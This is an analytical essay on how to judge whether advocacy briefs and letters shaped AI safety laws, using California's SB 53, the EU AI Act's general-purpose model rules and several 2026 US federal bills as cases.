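ControlAI's influence is clearest in Sobel's bill, which it drafted. It would mean much more if ControlAI's wording appeared in a government bill.

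Judging whether briefings led to speeches and questions requires a comparison. ControlAI knows when it first met each member, and Hansard, the official record, contains everything members say in the chamber. A researcher could count how often members mentioned superintelligence in the six months before and after their briefing, and compare that with the count over the same months for members whom ControlAI briefed later. Both groups eventually agreed to a meeting, so the comparison would partly account for the greater interest of members who accept one. If mentions rose in both groups at once, the news would be a more likely cause than the briefings. If they rose only after each member's own briefing, that would be fairly strong evidence that the briefings had an effect, though members might have asked for a meeting because they already planned to speak.

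The best evidence of why Burnham changed his position would be the papers his officials gave him before 30 November. ControlAI could fairly claim some of the credit if the officials cited the letter from the 70 parliamentarians or warned that backbenchers were restless about superintelligence, but not if they covered only the institute's warning and the cyberattack.

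## How can a brief's influence on a law be traced?

Governments rarely publish the kind of papers that would settle Burnham's case, so anyone asking whether a brief changed a law usually has to rely on indirect evidence. They can compare the brief's wording with the law's, establish the order of events, ask the people involved, and weigh other possible causes.

Matching wording is good evidence only when the wording is distinctive. Ten months after California enacted SB 53, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, repeated California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have chosen that combination independently, so the federal drafters almost certainly worked from California's text or from another that had copied it. The match doesn't show why they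 wanted a bill. A shared broad idea, such as independent evaluation, is much weaker evidence because so many people have proposed it.

Dates are most useful for ruling out claims of influence. A brief cannot have introduced a clause that was already in an earlier draft, though it may have helped keep the clause there. Tracing influence therefore requires comparing the last version of the bill before the brief arrived with the first version after it.

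People who help draft a bill know things that no document records, but they also have reasons to slant their accounts. Advocates need results to show donors, and sponsors like to thank groups whose support they want. In an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, said that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had improved their proposal after "substantial engagement and feedback". She was probably right, but she also hoped for further changes and so had reason to be gracious.

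Rival causes are the hardest part. A simple formula helps to weigh them:

> odds that the brief mattered, after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the brief mattered ÷ chance of it if the brief did not)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a brief influenced a bill, then finds that the bill requires independent evaluation, as the brief had asked. If that requirement was 90% likely with the brief's influence and 70% likely without it, the researcher's estimate should rise only to about 24%. If the bill instead repeats an odd phrase from the brief, and that was 60% likely with the brief's influence and 3% likely without it, the estimate should rise to about 83%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses too, but estimating them forces a group claiming credit to consider what would have happened without the brief.

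### California: from a veto to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to build a "kill switch" into their models, according to LaCasse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and that month asked three senior academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to report on how the state should govern generative AI. The draft came out in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. California enacted SB 53 that September.

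Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, argued neither for nor against any particular bill. They offered principles, which makes it harder to trace their influence through exact wording. The substance can still be compared:

| Principle in the report | What SB 53 does | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should publish more about safety practices and testing before release | Requires published safety frameworks and transparency reports | Close |
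| Whistleblowers need protection | Protects staff who handle severe risks | Close, but narrow |
| Authorities should collect reports of harm after release | Requires reports of four kinds of critical incident | Partial |
| Outside evaluators should examine models and have legal protection | Requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors | Weak |
| Thresholds should be easy to update or replace | Leaves changes to the legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Partial |

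The order of events is consistent with the report having influenced SB 53, and the law resembles the report in both purpose and detail. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that generate evidence for later decisions, and SB 53 mostly works that way.

Each match, however, could have come from another source. Major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legislator could have thought of requiring them without an expert group. The report mentions bills in Illinois and New York that would require companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. The EU's AI Act already required reporting of serious incidents. A drafter could have put together most of SB 53 from these materials without reading the report.

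The differences between SB 53 and the report also suggest the limits of the report's influence. If the law had followed the report closely, it would probably have gone further on outside evaluation. California addressed that only in 2026, in separate laws on verification organisations and a register of auditors. The amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered, which went against the principle that thresholds should be easy to update. Companies therefore seem to have influenced the details a good deal, even though Anthropic endorsed the result and trade associations opposed it.

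The veto probably did the most to change the approach. The governor had just rejected the first bill and asked experts for advice, and a second bill would also need his signature. The experts gave legislators measures that he could accept without appearing to reverse himself. Public pressure explains less of the change, because opinion was divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

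The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the report shaped SB 53's general approach, but weak that it shaped any single clause. An outside group claiming influence through the report would first need to show that it had influenced the report itself. That step is easier to check than most. The experts who reviewed the draft included Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The report's leaders then invited wider feedback, and the final version has a chapter on the criticisms and the changes made. A group that submitted comments can compare them with the March and June texts. If its point appears only in the June text, in similar words, the group has better evidence of influence than most lobbyists do.

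### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act between 2021 and 2024, while its institutions were considering the Act. Civil society groups argued for such rules in papers and letters. In the same period, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies and member governments lobbied over the text. With so many possible influences, the fact that a group asked for rules and later got them is weak evidence that it influenced the Act.

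A group can search MEPs' amendments for its own wording and may be able to show that an MEP adopted it. It can seldom trace that wording through the compromises and private talks that follow. The EU's register of lobbyists helps to identify rival influences, but it doesn't show whose wording a negotiator accepted.

ChatGPT's release is the most obvious rival explanation for the EU's rules. A researcher could test it by comparing the drafts from just before and just after the release. ChatGPT can't explain the origin of any rule already in the earlier drafts, though it may explain why the rule survived or grew stricter. A group that wants credit for the rules would also need a negotiator's notes or testimony showing that its paper settled a disputed point. Without such evidence, attributing the rules to any one paper or letter is guesswork.

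### The Senate letter of September 2026

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, joined by five individuals, wrote to the Senate's party leaders and members. The signatories ranged from safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute to Consumer Reports and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They made three demands, which they called the minimum for a federal law:

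- The government, not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluation should be mandatory, and should happen before companies use models internally as well as before release.
- Federal law should set a floor and leave states free to go further.

Three bills followed in November and December. The table gives a bill one point for each demand it meets and half a point for each demand it partly meets. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is a baseline because its sponsors introduced it before the letter.

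| Bill | Binding government standards | Mandatory independent evaluation | States may go further | Score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | No | Yes, for large developers | In part | 1.5 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes, by government evaluators | Yes | 3 |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through approval before release | Yes | Yes | 3 |

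The scoring is generous. It counts the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a binding standard, although much would depend on the approval criteria. It also leaves out whether each bill covers internal use.

The July bill already met half of the demands in this table, and the coalition's members had helped bring the others into circulation well before September. The table could therefore overstate the brief's influence if a coalition presented it as a success in its annual report.

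Independent evaluation was the least original proposal. In 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill, published by the U.S. Congress, that would have created a federal testing programme and required a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint included third-party audits, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted in its critique. Three days before the letter, Schiff publicly backed independent monitors inside AI companies and said he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, so the letter is very unlikely to have given him the idea behind the MONITOR Act. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* on September 14 that Senate negotiators were already considering sending government auditors to test companies' products.

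The trend toward protecting state laws was also under way two months before the coalition wrote. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the pre-emption in June's draft Great American AI Act, which would have applied to a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, according to Lori Trahan's office (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) shows that Trahan was already willing to revise the draft on June 9. A week later, more than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, demanded that Congress remove the pre-emption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). By July 23 the sponsors had narrowed it to three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, after seven weeks of stakeholder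 feedback, according to Capitol Releases.

The letter's demand for government standards is the one most likely to have influenced the SAFE AI Act. The Senate negotiators were discussing only a "duty of care", under which companies would show that they took reasonable precautions, and the Act's standards go further. But the idea of a federal safety agency also predates the letter. A bill in the previous Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

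The SAFE AI Act more closely matches a July paper by the letter's lead author, Americans for Responsible Innovation. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called for mandatory government standards and argued that the government should at first do the independent checking itself, because no private market of qualified assessors yet existed. The Act would use government evaluators in much the same way. The letter asked only that evaluators be independent, so if the group influenced this part of the bill, it was probably through the paper or private meetings. The idea may also have come from the Institute for Security and Technology, which had made a similar case for government-run assessment in June.

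The July paper also accepted narrow pre-emption in exchange for a strong federal law, but the September letter asked Congress to let states go further regardless. Public Knowledge, which signed the letter, had backed the July FRONTIER Act even though it lacked government safety standards and overrode some state laws. Both the advocates' demands and the bills became tougher over the summer. The advocates may have influenced legislators, or both may have been reacting to the same events.

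### What the sponsors and negotiators said

The sponsors cited events more readily than briefs. In announcing the SAFE AI Act, Representative Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. He added that the sponsors were seeking advice from experts and safety leaders, a group that could well include the letter's signatories. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for states. The coalition had also used the word "floor", but lawyers and politicians use that metaphor so often that the match doesn't show she took it from the coalition. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said it left room for her state, Utah, to set safeguards. She had a good local reason to protect state laws even if no one had written to her.

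Representative Whitesides's office explicitly credited one document, saying that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the July statement that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed. But the bill matches the statement only loosely. The employees wanted international work on pacing, while the bill would have a federal centre monitor how well AI systems do AI research. The coalition letter was a good match but got no public credit.

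The letter may have had an effect even though no one has credited it. Sponsors have a reason to cite worried employees but not a lobbying coalition, since employees make a bill look informed by experts and a coalition invites attacks on its donors. Still, if the letter had persuaded a sponsor, at least an aide or a signatory would probably have said so and produced the correspondence.

The letter's immediate results were poor. Thune, one of its two named recipients, was already negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the bill. The letter may have contributed to the impasse, because the bill would have overridden some state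 laws, and the coalition had just told Democrats not to trade those away. That would count as a kind of influence, since a coalition can make a compromise harder to reach as well as promote a bill. Nobody involved has publicly given that explanation, though, and President Trump had suggested on September 14 that he would not sign new AI rules.

### Incidents, resignations, money and elections

The summer's AI incidents explain much of the urgency. Lieu's office presented the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models under export controls. The day before the coalition letter, Hawley and Blumenthal cited attacks by groups of AI agents when they pressed for a vote on their own bill. Solender observes that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly after crises, and points to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that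 followed the pandemic and the attack of January 6, 2021. His examples also show that a crisis can make legislators willing to act without determining what they enact, since semiconductor subsidies had no obvious connection to the January 6 attack.

Before the attack, fear of what models could do had already influenced some legislators. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model persuaded her to support a federal bill.

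The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, has the clearest link to the Senate talks. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the negotiations told Semafor his warning was the main motive for the bill. This is good evidence because they were describing their own reasons within days. But his warning explains only why the senators began drafting, not the contents of the later bills, which came mostly from other people after the talks had stalled.

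OpenAI's lobbying probably made mandatory rules easier to support. On September 9, a week before the letter, its chief lobbyist publicly called for mandatory national safety requirements. A legislator who feared being called hostile to industry could quote the industry's best-known company. But OpenAI's request was too general to explain why one bill relied on government evaluators and another on private ones.

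Campaign money is harder to assess because donors often support candidates who already agree with them. A sponsor who took money from people worried about AI may have needed no persuading. The evidence would be stronger if a legislator changed position on a particular clause soon after the money arrived, with no incident or election in between, but spending totals for the whole campaign cannot show this.

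The midterm elections best explain why Trahan's revised bill now lets stronger state laws survive. According to LawAI, Representative Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption before he persuaded her. Pre-emption seems to have been a condition of his support. The revised bill came out without his name sixteen days after Democrats won the House, when Trahan no longer needed a Republican co-sponsor to get a hearing. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic victory would probably put the party's own framework ahead of the bipartisan one. The elections explain the SAFE AI Act less well, because it has a Republican sponsor and also protects state laws.

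The evidence that the September letter itself changed any of the three bills is weak, because its demands were already circulating, its main recipients failed to agree on a bill, and other causes account for most of what followed. The evidence is stronger, though still only moderate, that the longer campaign by the same groups helped to narrow pre-emption in the summer and put government evaluators on the agenda. Americans for Responsible Innovation promised a detailed legislative proposal shortly after its July paper, and comparing that proposal with the SAFE AI Act's draft could strengthen or weaken the case for the campaign's influence. If the two share unusual definitions, numbers or exceptions that appear in no earlier bill, the group will have a strong claim to have shaped the text.
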